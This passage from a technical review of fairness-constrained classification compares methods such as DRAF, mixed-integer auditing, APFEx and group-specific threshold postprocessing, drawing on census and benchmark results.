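On unseen data from California, the reduction lowered inequality by 18% with five groups but only 3% with ten. Across all eight states, it raised inequality by 7% with five groups and 15% with ten. Dentcheva and Tian suggest that constraining ten rates at once, several of them estimated from very few positive examples, may overfit the constraint.

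Overfitting explains only part of this, because seven of the eight test populations differ from the training population. With ten groups, a statistical test rejected equal rates in 14 of 100 Californian runs for the plain classifier and 5 for the reduction, so by that measure the constraint still helped in California. In Georgia, the counts were 6 and 33. The reduction also had a lower F1 score, which combines precision and recall, across all states (0.656 against 0.670). People outside California would have had both less accurate predictions and less equal treatment.

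With ten groups, two other constrained methods had almost the same inequality as the plain classifier (0.0424 and 0.0426), and the test rejected them slightly less often. Dentcheva and Tian's own method, which penalizes differences in risk between groups instead of imposing fixed constraints, reduced inequality to 0.0298.

A fairness constraint has little to correct in this dataset. The share of Californians with public coverage varies only from 36.0% to 39.4% across the ten groups, and the test rejected the plain classifier in 8% of all runs, compared with about 5% expected for a perfectly fair one. Dentcheva and Tian also trained on 14,000 people from Adult and tested on 6,000 from the same population. There, by contrast, the test rejected equal rates for men and women in 76% of runs with the plain classifier and 12% with the reduction. The reduction raised the lower of the two true positive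 rates from 83% to 94% of the higher one.

Fairness constraints can carry over to new people when the groups are few and large and the disparity is real. The subgroup algorithm works with far more groups and, in the four-dataset study, with a seventh of the data or less, so I expect its gains to shrink more on new data. But its auditor constrains large subgroups more tightly than small ones. Himmelreich and colleagues criticize this weighting, but it should limit how much the gains shrink.

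### Distance from the true frontier

A designer with limited data also cannot know the true frontier exactly. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) work out how far off the designer will be in a simpler setting with two groups, red and blue, and one linear regression for both. Each group's error is its mean squared error, and unfairness is the difference between these errors. The designer chooses a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and looks for the model that minimizes $\lambda$ times the red error plus $1-\lambda$ times the blue error. Under mild conditions, varying $\lambda$ traces out the whole frontier.

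A model fitted to a sample can never have a lower weighted error than the true optimum, so one group's error can fall below its level at the optimum only if the other's rises. When the designer knows how the features vary within each group, the excess weighted error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the sample size $n$ grows. Each group's error fluctuates by a much larger amount, proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and in a large sample it is about as likely to fall as to rise. A model can therefore come very close to its overall accuracy target and still miss its fairness target.

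Fallah and colleagues also bound the error along the entire frontier at once. With $d$ features and $n_r$ and $n_b$ people in the two groups, the distance between the intended and actual pair of errors is, with high probability and for every $\lambda$, at most

$$C\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{n_r}} + \frac{k}{n_r} + \sqrt{\frac{k}{n_b}} + \frac{k}{n_b}\right),$$

where $k = d + \log(8/\delta)$, $\delta$ sets the allowed chance of failure, and $C$ does not depend on the sample sizes. The smaller group dominates the sum. With 1,900 red people and 100 blue people, the square-root term is more than four times as large for the blue group, and doubling the red sample would hardly help.

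The best way to divide a sampling budget depends on how much the groups differ. If features predict outcomes similarly in both groups, the designer should sample more from the group with more weight in the objective, noisier outcomes or more variable features. If the relationships differ greatly and the designer must also estimate how the features vary, roughly equal samples are better, even if one group has more weight. Under this analysis, extra data on a small group is valuable, whereas collecting it can worsen a developer's γ.

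These results concern two groups and squared error, not false positive rates in thousands of subgroups. The same uneven effect on the groups appears in an extension to logistic regression, which suggests that it is not specific to linear regression.

Statistical tests for this kind of two-group frontier also exist. In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024), Liu and Molinari estimate the frontier from data, derive the distribution of the estimation error, and estimate how far a given algorithm is from the fairest point. Their method could give published frontiers margins of error, which the frontiers for the four datasets lack. But the theory applies to large samples, so it would be of little help with 396 pupils.

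## Other ways to train for many subgroups at once

The subgroup algorithm's regression auditor can miss the worst subgroup, and its fictitious play may take very long to converge. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 replace one or both of these parts. DRAF, the doubly-regressing approach, uses gradient steps to train one adversary for all groups. A mixed-integer method uses an exact solver to find the worst subgroup. APFEx penalizes the average gap between groups instead of searching for the worst subgroup.

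### DRAF: one adversary for all groups

Kim and colleagues begin with a list of groups, each of which can be any union of full combinations of attribute values. They recommend listing every value of a single attribute, every pair of values of two attributes, and every full combination above a minimum size. If the model gives person $i$ a score $f_i$ between 0 and 1, its unfairness is the largest value of

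$$\left|\operatorname{mean}_{i \in W}\, g(f_i) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin W}\, g(f_i)\right|$$

over all listed groups $W$ and all functions $g$ in a chosen class. If $g$ were a step from 0 to 1 at the decision threshold, this would be a gap in rates of positive predictions. Other choices of $g$ compare the rest of the score distribution, so a model cannot pass by nudging a few people across the threshold.

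Computing this directly would take a separate search for $g$ in every group. DRAF merges the searches. Let $c_i$ be a list with one entry per group, +1 if person $i$ belongs to it and −1 otherwise, and let $v$ be a list of weights on the groups, scaled to length 1. With $\mu_v$ as the average of $v^\top c_i$, the quantity that Kim and colleagues define simplifies to

$$DR^2(f,v,g) = \frac{2\sum_i g(f_i)\,(v^\top c_i - \mu_v)}{\sum_i (v^\top c_i - \mu_v)^2}.$$

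If $v$ puts all its weight on one group, this equals the difference between the two means above. Its maximum over all $v$ and $g$ is therefore at least as large as the unfairness of the worst group. DRAF adds an increasing function of $DR^2$, multiplied by a penalty weight, to the model's ordinary loss. It alternates between a gradient step that changes the model to lower the total and one that changes $v$ and $g$ to raise $DR^2$.

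The maximum of $DR^2$ is an upper bound on every listed group's gap, so if it is small, every gap is small. But gradient steps may not find the maximum, and then the bound fails for the same reason that the regression auditor's γ is only a lower bound. The maximum can also be far larger than the true gap. If the list contains both men and women, weights of $a$ and $b$ on them give the true gap divided by $a-b$, which grows without limit as $a$ approaches $b$. This does not seem to have caused trouble in practice. On a dataset of online comments, Kim and colleagues found that the learned weights fell almost entirely on a single group, and $DR^2$ equals the true gap when all the weight is on one group.

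They also bound how far a measured gap can exceed the true one. The bound depends on the size of the smallest listed group and only logarithmically on the number of groups. On Communities and Crime, the list has about 650 groups. If the smallest has 20 communities, the bound exceeds 2, which is uninformative because two averages of scores between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1.

### DRAF's trade-off curves

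The main experiments train small neural networks and measure demographic parity on held-out data. Subgroup disparity is the counterpart of γ for positive prediction rates, computed only over full combinations of attributes. One competing method penalizes gaps in each attribute separately, and another penalizes the worst full combination.

| Dataset | Full combinations present | DRAF against the single-attribute penalty | DRAF against the worst-combination penalty |
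|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,180 | Better on subgroup and marginal disparity | Better on marginal disparity only |
| Adult | 16 | Slightly worse on test data, level on training data | Level |
| SparseAdult | 16, five of them cut to 46–60 rows | Better, mainly at strict fairness levels | Better, mainly at strict fairness levels |
| ACSIncome (US census survey) | – | About level | About level |

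DRAF helps when many subgroups are tiny and makes little difference otherwise. In Communities and Crime, an extreme case, eighteen yes-or-no attributes allow 262,144 combinations, but only 1,180 occur and only five contain more than 1% of the communities. The other 1,175 can each have a disparity of at most 0.01, so any larger subgroup disparity comes from those five.

The worst-combination penalty labelled GerryFair is Kim and colleagues' own version of the subgroup algorithm, which they wrote because the public code does not cover demographic parity. It adds a smoothed maximum over full combinations to a network's loss and trains by gradient descent. It has no auditor, threshold rules or randomized classifier, so these curves do not show how the original algorithm would have performed.

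The change matters for DRAF's one advantage over this rival on Communities and Crime. A penalty on the finest combinations of attributes can leave a large gap in a whole single-attribute group, which the original's threshold rules would cover. DRAF had the same problem when Kim and colleagues removed single-attribute groups from its list, and its marginal disparity got worse even where subgroup disparity was low.

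On test data, DRAF consistently narrowed the gaps of large subgroups compared with an unconstrained model, but the improvement for small subgroups was around zero or negative, whatever minimum size Kim and colleagues chose.

Its running time grows slowly with the number of subgroups. On 65,536 artificial rows with random attributes, going from 16 to 1,024 subgroups added 5% to the running time, and going to 16,384 added 27%. With 16,384 subgroups, the average subgroup has four rows, far below the lowest minimum size in the main experiments (0.1% of the data). The test therefore shows how running time scales to many subgroups only if it applied no minimum size.

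Another experiment on Adult used a measure closer to γ. A version of DRAF for equalized odds lowered the worst size-weighted gap in false positive rates across combinations from 0.0284 to 0.0004, while accuracy fell from 85.5% to 80.4%. The weights are shares of truly negative people, so the γ values would be about a quarter lower. FairICP, an adversarial method, reached 0.0043 at the same accuracy. Randomly replacing predictions with "low income" would lower accuracy to about 76% for the same reduction as DRAF's. DRAF improves the trade-off because its accuracy is about four points higher than that and it also equalizes true positive rates.

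### Mixed-integer optimization: an exact search

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* uses a mixed-integer program both to audit and to train. This is an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, general-purpose solvers can find the best solution and prove that no better one exists.

The audit looks for a conjunction, such as "female and white". Each attribute value gets a yes-or-no variable indicating whether the conjunction requires it, and linear inequalities make a person a member only if they have every required value. The solver maximizes the unfairness of the resulting group. It can also search over linear threshold rules, but this is much harder because it takes a yes-or-no variable for every row instead of every attribute value. Conjunctions are also easier to read. On one dataset, the worst conjunction was white women,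 while the worst threshold rule had 18 coefficients.

The paper relates γ to another measure, maximum subgroup discrepancy. It compares the people a classifier labels positive with those it labels negative, and takes the largest difference, over all subgroups, between a subgroup's share of the first set and its share of the second. To match γ, both sets must contain only truly negative people. If $F$ is the overall false positive rate and $p_0$ the share of people who are truly negative, then for every subgroup $g$

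$$\text{discrepancy}(g) = \frac{\alpha(g)\,\beta(g,D)}{p_0\,F(1-F)}.$$

In the example of the blue men and green women, blue men make up half of the truly negative people labelled positive and none of those labelled negative, so the discrepancy is 0.5. The right-hand side, 0.0625 / (0.5 × 0.25), is also 0.5.

Since the denominator does not depend on the subgroup, the same subgroup is worst under both measures, and an auditor can use either. They differ as training targets. On data with 70% true negatives, a γ of 0.005 means a discrepancy of 0.08 if the false positive rate is 10%, but 0.36 if it is 2%. A classifier can lower γ simply by making fewer false positives, but that alone does not lower discrepancy. A constant classifier has a γ of zero, but its discrepancy is undefined because one of the two sets is empty.

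Discrepancy proved too hard to use as a training constraint, because it adds several constraints per row and the solver often failed to reach a useful solution in time. The main training experiments therefore limit γ itself. They minimize the false positive rate plus the false negative rate under that limit. The solver starts without fairness constraints. Whenever it finds a promising classifier, a second search looks for a subgroup above the limit, and if there is one, the solver adds a constraint for that subgroup and continues. This keeps the problem small:

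| Dataset (California, 2018) | Rows available | Protected attributes | Possible conjunctions | Constraints added, conjunctions | Constraints added, threshold rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 195,665 | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| ACS Travel Time | 172,508 | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 | 10.7 |
| ACS Mobility | 80,329 | 11 | 11,567,699 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| ACS Employment | 378,817 | 11 | 18,381,599 | 22.5 | 15.9 |
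| ACS Public Coverage | 138,554 | 12 | 56,008,799 | 9.9 | 13.9 |

The last two columns are averages. No run needed more than 47 constraints. If the final search proves that no subgroup exceeds γ, the classifier meets the limit for every subgroup in the class, at least on the training data. But each search had a five-minute cap, so it can end without a proof.

### The exact search against GerryFair

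Here GerryFair, the public version of the subgroup algorithm, was a baseline. The first comparison tested only the auditors, on samples of 50,000 rows. It treated the true labels as a classifier's predictions and measured size-weighted gaps in positive rates. The solver, given 10,000 seconds and the same class of threshold rules, consistently found subgroups with notably more unfairness than GerryFair's auditor did. The solver had an advantage because it started from GerryFair's answer when that was numerically stable and from a logistic regression otherwise. But the improvement confirms that the regression auditor can miss the worst subgroup by a meaningful margin, so some classifiers that pass its audit should fail.

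The audit also works on whole datasets. The solver usually came within 2% of its final answer in a few minutes, although on ACS Employment, the largest dataset, it took about 1.3 hours to overtake GerryFair.

Training is more limited, and the experiments used linear classifiers, with 10,000 rows each for training and testing and four hours per run. The limit on γ was 0.01, except on ACS Mobility, where the experimenters lowered it to 0.005 because the unconstrained classifier already met 0.01. The solver's classifiers lost little accuracy and kept almost exactly to the limit on the training data. On test data, γ was mostly below 1.5 times the limit, and classifiers trained against threshold rules usually stayed within the limit itself.

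GerryFair ran for up to 2,880 rounds, which often took almost twice as long as the solver. The solver's threshold-rule classifiers were often at least as accurate as GerryFair's and stayed within the unfairness limit more reliably. On ACS Public Coverage, GerryFair was less accurate and exceeded the limit even on its own training data. This may be because it had not converged, since most runs on Communities and Crime needed about 8,000 rounds to settle.

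The experiments use one limit per dataset, so each dataset yields a single point rather than a frontier. A γ of 0.01 is also fairly loose, as it allows a ten-point gap in a subgroup of mass 0.10. More complex classifiers are not yet practical. When the solver trained sets of three logical rules, it sometimes had difficulty finding a model that predicted well.

### APFEx: no worst subgroup

*APFEx* treats error and unfairness as separate objectives. With $K$ groups, one for each full combination of attribute values, and $M_i$ as a smoothed rate of positive predictions or true positive rate in group $i$, the unfairness objective is

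$$L_{\text{fair}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} |M_i - M_j|.$$

This averages the gap over all pairs of groups, so it can hide one badly treated group. If 15 of 16 groups have the same rate and the last differs by 50 points, the average gap is only about 6 points. The reported results use the largest gap between any two groups, without weighting by size.

Training switches between three ways of choosing the next step. The first combines the gradients of the objectives so that, to a first approximation, no objective gets worse. The second puts more weight on the objective that has improved least. The third, used when progress stalls, draws the weights at random.

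The theorem guarantees convergence only to Pareto-stationary points, where no small change improves all objectives at once. This is much weaker than the convergence to Pareto-optimal solutions claimed in the abstract. For example, a constant classifier has zero unfairness, the lowest possible value, so no change can improve that objective, and the classifier is Pareto-stationary however inaccurate it is.

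The table gives APFEx's accuracy when it trains on full combinations. COMPAS is a criminal-justice dataset used to predict reoffending, and CelebA consists of face photographs.

| Dataset | Plain model | Parity loss | True positive loss | Both losses | Largest gaps reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.8330 | 0.7603 | 0.7603 | 0.7611 | 0 |
| COMPAS | 0.6512 | 0.4578 | 0.4578 | 0.5422 | 0 |
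| German Credit | 0.7724 | 0.6850 | 0.6850 | 0.6850 | 0 |
| Heart Disease | 0.8219 | 0.4243 | 0.4243 | 0.5757 | 0 |
| CelebA | 0.8593 | 0.8449 | 0.8524 | 0.8490 | 0.006–0.030 |

The subgroup algorithm was not among the baselines, which were a plain model and several methods built for single attributes or sums of them.

### What the zeros mean

On the four tabular datasets, every gap is 0.0000 with a standard deviation of 0.0000 over ten runs. This is suspicious in itself, because even a classifier that ignored group membership would show some gaps on test data by chance, unless it made the same prediction for everyone. Chance gaps would be especially likely on Heart Disease, which has 303 patients in total.

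The accuracies suggest the same thing. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) puts the ratio of low to high earners on Adult at roughly three to one, so predicting that everyone is a low earner is right about 75% of the time. APFEx's accuracy of 0.7603 is about one percentage point above that estimate. A rival method in the same table is also listed with zero gaps on Adult, at an accuracy of 0.7606.

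On COMPAS, the accuracies of 0.4578 and 0.5422 add up to 1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.0130. Two constant classifiers with opposite labels would produce this pattern, because one is right exactly where the other is wrong. The Heart Disease accuracies also add up to 1, with equal standard deviations of 0.0555. On German Credit, the accuracy is 0.6850 in every run for all three versions. Published shares of positive predictions would show whether the classifiers are constant on all four datasets.

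These classifiers are almost certainly constant. If so, their zero gaps show only that unfairness can be removed by losing no more accuracy than the best constant classifier loses. On Adult, that loss is about seven points relative to the plain model. The COMPAS model with an accuracy of 0.4578 loses more than necessary, since reversing all its predictions would raise accuracy to 0.5422 and leave every gap at zero. APFEx's apparent advantage on Adult over a rival trained on single attributes would also be unconvincing.

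The same collapse seems to affect a version of APFEx that handles several attributes separately. On Adult, its average gap in true positive rates is 0.0051, with a standard deviation of 0.0153. Ten non-negative numbers can have a standard deviation three times their mean only if nine of them are zero. The accuracy of 0.7678 ± 0.0216 also fits nine constant classifiers and one useful model with an accuracy of about 0.83.

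On CelebA, by contrast, the classifiers work, with small but nonzero gaps and accuracy within 1.5 points of the plain model's. APFEx's margin is modest, since the strongest competing method has an accuracy of 0.8423 and gaps of 0.007 and 0.034.

Monnier and colleagues penalize the mutual information between predictions and group membership, which measures how much one reveals about the other. They plot the majority label's accuracy next to their results, which makes a collapse easy to see. In a comparison on Adult with 20 groups, a competing method cut the summed gaps in positive rates from 1.10 to 0.021, but its accuracy was 0.760. With a stronger penalty, its accuracy fell to 0.602 and the gaps rose to 0.081, both worse than a constant label. Monnier and colleagues' method reduced the gaps to 0.191 at an accuracy of 0.788, about 1.3 points higher than random replacement would give with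 the same gaps (about 0.775).

### Why these curves do not fit over the 2019 ones

| Method | Disparity | Groups compared | Rows used for the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup algorithm (2019 frontiers) | False positive rates, weighted by size | Linear threshold rules | Training rows; Law School and Adult balanced |
| DRAF | Mainly demographic parity, weighted by size | Full combinations and single attributes | Test rows |
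| Mixed-integer method | False positive rates, weighted by size | Conjunctions or threshold rules | Training and test rows |
| APFEx | Demographic parity and true positive rates, unweighted | Full combinations | Test rows |

The frontier's shape depends on which disparity is measured. A perfect classifier has no false positives, so if γ measures false-positive disparity, its γ is zero and the frontier is a single point with no loss of accuracy. The same classifier violates demographic parity if positive labels are more common in some groups than in others. On Communities and Crime, demographic parity would require equal rates of "high crime" predictions across groups of communities whose crime rates differ, which lowers accuracy however good the features are.

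The vertical axes also differ because the baseline error on Adult is 0.50 in the balanced 2019 sample and about 0.24 in the full data that DRAF and APFEx use. The mixed-integer method is closest to the original set-up, using the same γ and linear classifiers. But it minimizes an error that weights both classes equally, returns one fixed classifier instead of a randomized one, and has no published results on any of the four original datasets.

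## Census data: fairness training against group-specific thresholds

Nearly all the methods covered so far build fairness into training. With postprocessing, a developer instead trains the most accurate model available, then sets a separate threshold on its score for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced this version of postprocessing in 2016. It needs only one trained model and no auditor, so any more elaborate method should outperform it. A large comparison on census data found that fairness training did not, at least for a few large groups, although earlier and much smaller comparisons had suggested that it did.

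### The 2018 test curves

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* first compared the reduction behind the marginal algorithm with postprocessing. Its curves show results on held-out data, unlike the frontiers for the four datasets. Agarwal and colleagues trained on 75% of each dataset and tested on the rest.

| Dataset | Rows | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Gender; in a second run, gender by race (white or not) |
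| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Black and white defendants |
| Law School | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Black and white candidates |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | A prestigious occupation | Gender |

The base learners were logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The reduction ran with allowed gaps from 0.001 to 0.1 between a group's rate and the overall rate, with no weighting by group size. Some runs required demographic parity and others equalized odds. The reduction was compared with postprocessing under both criteria, and under demographic parity it was also compared with two methods from 2012: reweighting, which changes the weight of each training example so that group and label become independent, and relabelling, which flips the training labels of people near the decision boundary and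 retrains.

The reduction matched or beat all three, up to statistical uncertainty. Relabelling often produced classifiers that others dominated. Reweighting reached the frontier but often left a lot of disparity. Postprocessing lowered disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the reduction sometimes did the same with lower error.

Almost every method removed most of the disparity with little extra error, though the Dutch census was the main exception. The labels are part of the reason the added error was small. Only about 5% of the people in the full Law School data fail the exam, so the added error there could not exceed about five points.

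The evidence against postprocessing was weaker than it looked. The COMPAS test set has only about 2,000 people, so a gap of roughly three points between the two groups' false positive rates is within one standard error. The reduction may therefore have gained accuracy by leaving a few points of real disparity, while postprocessing was set to remove disparity completely. Postprocessing also removed disparity on the training examples, which may have put it at a disadvantage because boosted trees fit those examples better than new ones.

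### Unequal slack and unequal base models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that two errors had confounded comparisons like this one for years.

One difference is how much disparity each method is allowed to leave. Fairness training usually leaves some, but researchers typically ran postprocessing at exact equality, because the 2016 paper gave a simple search for that case and popular software lacked an efficient method for anything looser. A method that leaves a gap of 0.05 will often be more accurate than one that leaves no gap, so its higher accuracy isn't evidence that it is better at reducing disparity.

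Unequal base models can also distort the comparison. If a new method trains a large boosted ensemble and the postprocessing baseline adjusts a weaker model, the new method may outperform the baseline only because its scores are better.

Cruz and Hardt address the second error with unprocessing. Suppose a fairness method produces a classifier B with an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.05, while a postprocessed model A has an accuracy of 0.79 and no gap, so neither dominates the other. Cruz and Hardt take B's scores and choose the group thresholds that maximize accuracy with no fairness constraint. The result, B*, is an unconstrained version of B that they can compare with other unconstrained models. They can also postprocess B's scores to a gap of 0.05 and compare the result with B. If the fairness training had achieved something that thresholds can't, B would be more accurate than the postprocessed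 version.

Unprocessing hardly changes a model that never had a fairness constraint. Such models tend to be calibrated within each group, meaning that about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are truly positive, whichever group they belong to. A positive label for a person with score $r$ then has an expected cost of $1-r$ times the cost of a false positive, and a negative label has an expected cost of $r$ times the cost of a false negative. The two are equal at

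$$t = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}},$$

which contains nothing about the group. If both mistakes cost the same, the most accurate threshold is 0.5 for everyone, and an ordinary model already uses it.

### A linear program over ROC curves

To correct for unequal slack, Cruz and Hardt needed a way to postprocess to any chosen gap, and they used ROC curves to do it. A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold on a score falls from 1 to 0, with both rates climbing from 0 to 1. Choosing randomly between two thresholds can reach any point on the line segment between their points on the curve, so the pairs of rates available to group $s$ fill a convex region $D_s$.

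Let $u_s$ and $v_s$ be the false and true positive rates of group $s$, and let $\alpha_s$ and $\pi_s$ be the shares of all people who are in the group and truly negative or truly positive. The most accurate classifier with a gap of at most $r$ between any two groups $a$ and $b$ solves

$$\min \sum_s \big[\alpha_s u_s + \pi_s(1 - v_s)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad (u_s, v_s) \in D_s,\;\; |u_a - u_b| \le r,\;\; |v_a - v_b| \le r.$$

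On a finite dataset each $D_s$ is a polygon, so this is a linear program with two variables per group. A solver usually finishes in a few seconds. The minimum error is convex in $r$, for the same reason that the ideal error-γ frontier is convex. Cruz and Hardt released the method as the Python package error-parity.

A small example shows why removing unfairness can increase error. Suppose two groups are the same size, and half of each is truly positive. With the best thresholds, group A has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.8, and group B has 0.1 and 0.6. The false positive rates are equal, so γ is zero for these groups and limiting it would not increase the error. Equalized odds also requires equal true positive rates. If the model predicts B's outcomes so much less accurately that no threshold for B comes near A's rates, one solution is to lower A's true positive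 rate to 0.6. That adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the error. With a slack of 0.05, A's rate can stay at 0.65, and the increase falls to 0.0375. The extra mistakes are all made on truly positive people in group A, some of them picked at random, and nobody in group B benefits.

Cruz and Hardt note more generally that exact equality can require randomized predictions that keep every group but one below its best achievable accuracy. In the example they plot, a slack of 0.05 removes the need for randomization.

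### Eleven thousand models

The main experiments use five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. The protected attribute is race, with four groups: white, black, Asian and "other".

| Task | Rows | Prediction | Highest accuracy | Fairness method behind the most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 1.6 million | Income | 0.821 | None |
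| ACSTravelTime | 1.4 million | Commuting time | 0.713 | Correlation remover |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 1.1 million | Health insurance coverage | 0.808 | None |
| ACSMobility | 0.6 million | Change of address | 0.770 | Grid search |
| ACSEmployment | 2.3 million | Employment status | 0.831 | Correlation remover |

Cruz and Hardt combined four ordinary learners (gradient-boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods. Learned fair representations and the correlation remover alter the features before training. The exponentiated-gradient reduction (the marginal algorithm's method) and its grid-search variant change the penalties for mistakes during training, and FairGBM builds constraints into boosted trees. Not every combination works. Those that do, plus the four learners on their own, total 20.

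For each task, they went through four steps:

1. Train 50 models per pairing, each with randomly chosen settings, on 60% of the rows. This gives 1,000 models.
2. Unprocess all 1,000 on a validation set of 20% and pick the most accurate one, ignoring fairness.
3. Solve the linear program for that model on the same validation rows, for allowed gaps in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the resulting curve with the 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

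They repeated the five tasks with only the white and black groups and added the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), which brought the total to 11 settings and 11,000 models. The computation took 20,526 processor hours.

In all 11 settings, the most accurate model with group thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. If anything, the set-up gives the other models an advantage, because some of 1,000 models will look good on test data by luck, whereas Cruz and Hardt chose the postprocessed model before they used the test set.

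Among the fairness methods, the exponentiated-gradient reduction and FairGBM had the best trade-offs. Learned fair representations could reach low disparity, but with a large loss of accuracy. Models from fairness training missed their target gaps by widely varying amounts, while group-specific thresholds came closer.

The base learner mattered a great deal. The most accurate model on each of the five tasks used boosted trees. On ACSIncome and ACSPublicCoverage, no logistic regression model, with or without a fairness method, reached the region of high accuracy and low disparity that Cruz and Hardt enlarge in their plots. The frontiers of Kearns and colleagues all use linear classifiers, so some of the error along them may come from the model class rather than the fairness constraint.

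On three of the five tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method after the researchers had undone its constraint. The benefit lies in more accurate scores, which thresholds can then turn into decisions at any level of disparity, so the result does not favour fairness training over thresholds. Cruz and Hardt suggest that computing time partly explains the higher accuracy. The exponentiated-gradient reduction trains many models and takes at least ten times as long as a plain boosted ensemble, so an unconstrained learner given the same computing time might do equally well.

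MEPS is the weakest case. The task is to predict who will use medical services at least ten times in a year, with three groups defined by race and ethnicity. The dataset has 49,075 rows, 23,380 of them used for training, and the confidence intervals are the widest in the study. Postprocessing still matched or beat everything else, but such wide intervals make a match easy to achieve. Cruz and Hardt point out that scores trained on less data may be further from the true probabilities, a condition under which postprocessing should start to fail.

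### The cost on ACSIncome, with few groups and more

On ACSIncome, the most accurate four-group model had a gap of 0.38, meaning that the larger of the two rate differences was 38 percentage points for the pair of groups that differed most. When the data included only white and black people, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.16. On the other four tasks, the most accurate two-group models had gaps below 0.1 before any correction. The gaps on ACSMobility and ACSEmployment were below 0.01, which is too small to distinguish good fairness methods from bad ones.

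This measure is the largest gap between any two groups, so for a fixed classifier, adding groups can raise it but not lower it. Unlike γ, it also ignores group size, so a gap involving one small group counts as much as an equal gap between two large groups.

Cruz and Hardt plot how much accuracy is lost by closing the gap on ACSIncome but do not give the figure in the text. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, give figures for the same dataset. They trained a three-layer neural network on 30% of the rows, fitted several postprocessors on 35% and tested on the remaining 35%, with 50 random seeds. Their table separates false positive rates from true positive rates, which allows a comparison with γ. They limited each constrained gap to 0.05, except in the last row, where the limit was 0.10.

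| Groups | Constrained | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Equalized odds | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Equalized odds, demographic parity, precision | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | Nothing | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 5 | Equalized odds | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
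| 5 | Equalized odds, demographic parity, precision | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 5 | True positive rate, precision, false omission rate | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and the false omission rate is the share of negative predictions that are wrong. The equalized-odds rows come from an existing postprocessor, and the other constrained rows from Jiang and Dobriban's own method.

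Equalized odds lowered accuracy by about one point with both two groups and five. Both accuracies are rounded, so the true drop could be anywhere between almost nothing and almost two points. With five groups, equalized odds reduced the true positive gap from 0.24 to 0.06. To achieve the same reduction, random replacement would have had to overwrite three quarters of all predictions with a constant label. The remaining gap is slightly above the limit of 0.05, and sampling error is not the reason, because the same gap appears on the rows used to set the thresholds.

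The disparity on ACSIncome grew with the number of groups, while the accuracy lost by removing most of it barely changed. This can happen because error is averaged over everyone. If the largest gap involves a small group, moving that group's threshold closes the gap while changing few predictions. But a small group can also cause a large loss of accuracy. If the model predicts that group's outcomes badly, exact equalized odds requires equally bad predictions for the large groups.

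The additional disparity is nearly all in true positive rates. The gap in false positive rates is 0.08 with two groups and 0.09 with five. A subgroup's γ cannot exceed a quarter of the difference between its false positive rate and everybody else's, so for any combination of these five groups γ is at most about 0.02 before any correction, compared with 0.026 on Communities and Crime. The gap of 0.38 therefore does not indicate severe unfairness in the sense of Kearns and colleagues.

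Constraints on precision reduce accuracy far more. Adding precision and demographic parity to equalized odds lowers accuracy to 0.75 with two groups and to 0.69 with five, so the number of groups matters here. Better tuning of the thresholds would not help, since an impractical reference version that Jiang and Dobriban fitted directly to the test data also reached only 0.75 and 0.69.

The last row shows that unfairness can grow in a measure left without a limit. With limits on true positive rates, precision and false omission rates, accuracy fell to 0.57 and the gap in false positive rates rose from 0.09 to 0.57. A classifier can therefore meet three fairness criteria while wrongly labelling more than half of the truly negative people in one group and a far smaller share in another. With two groups, the reference version fitted to the test data met the same three limits at an accuracy of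 0.79, with a false positive gap of 0.07.

### Why thresholds are hard to beat

Cruz and Hardt's findings roughly match earlier theory. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, postprocessing them is nearly optimal under equalized odds. Later researchers constructed counterexamples for models without this property, but none of the 11,000 models was one. Boosted trees trained on a million rows of tabular data probably produce scores close enough to the true probabilities for the 2016 result to apply.

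An exchange argument shows why. Suppose that, within one group, a classifier gives a positive label to some people with a 50% chance of being truly positive and a negative label to others with an 80% chance. Removing the positive label from 10 people in the first set eliminates, on average, five false positives and five true positives. Giving it to 25 people in the second set adds five false positives and 20 true positives. The false positive rate stays the same, and the classifier makes 15 fewer mistakes. Exchanges like this remain possible until everyone labeled positive is at least as likely to be truly positive as everyone labeled negative, at which point the classifier is using a threshold.

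Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove a much more general version. They let the decision maker assign any sensible values to right and wrong decisions, and they measure fairness by any function of the groups' average benefits. This covers differences in positive predictions, false positive rates or precision, as well as criteria that favour the worst-off group. They allow every possible decision rule, including ones that use the protected attribute. Every rule on the frontier then consists of group-specific thresholds on the true probability, whether fairness is partial or exact. The theorem applies to one fairness score at a time, so it does not cover equalized odds, which constrains two rates.

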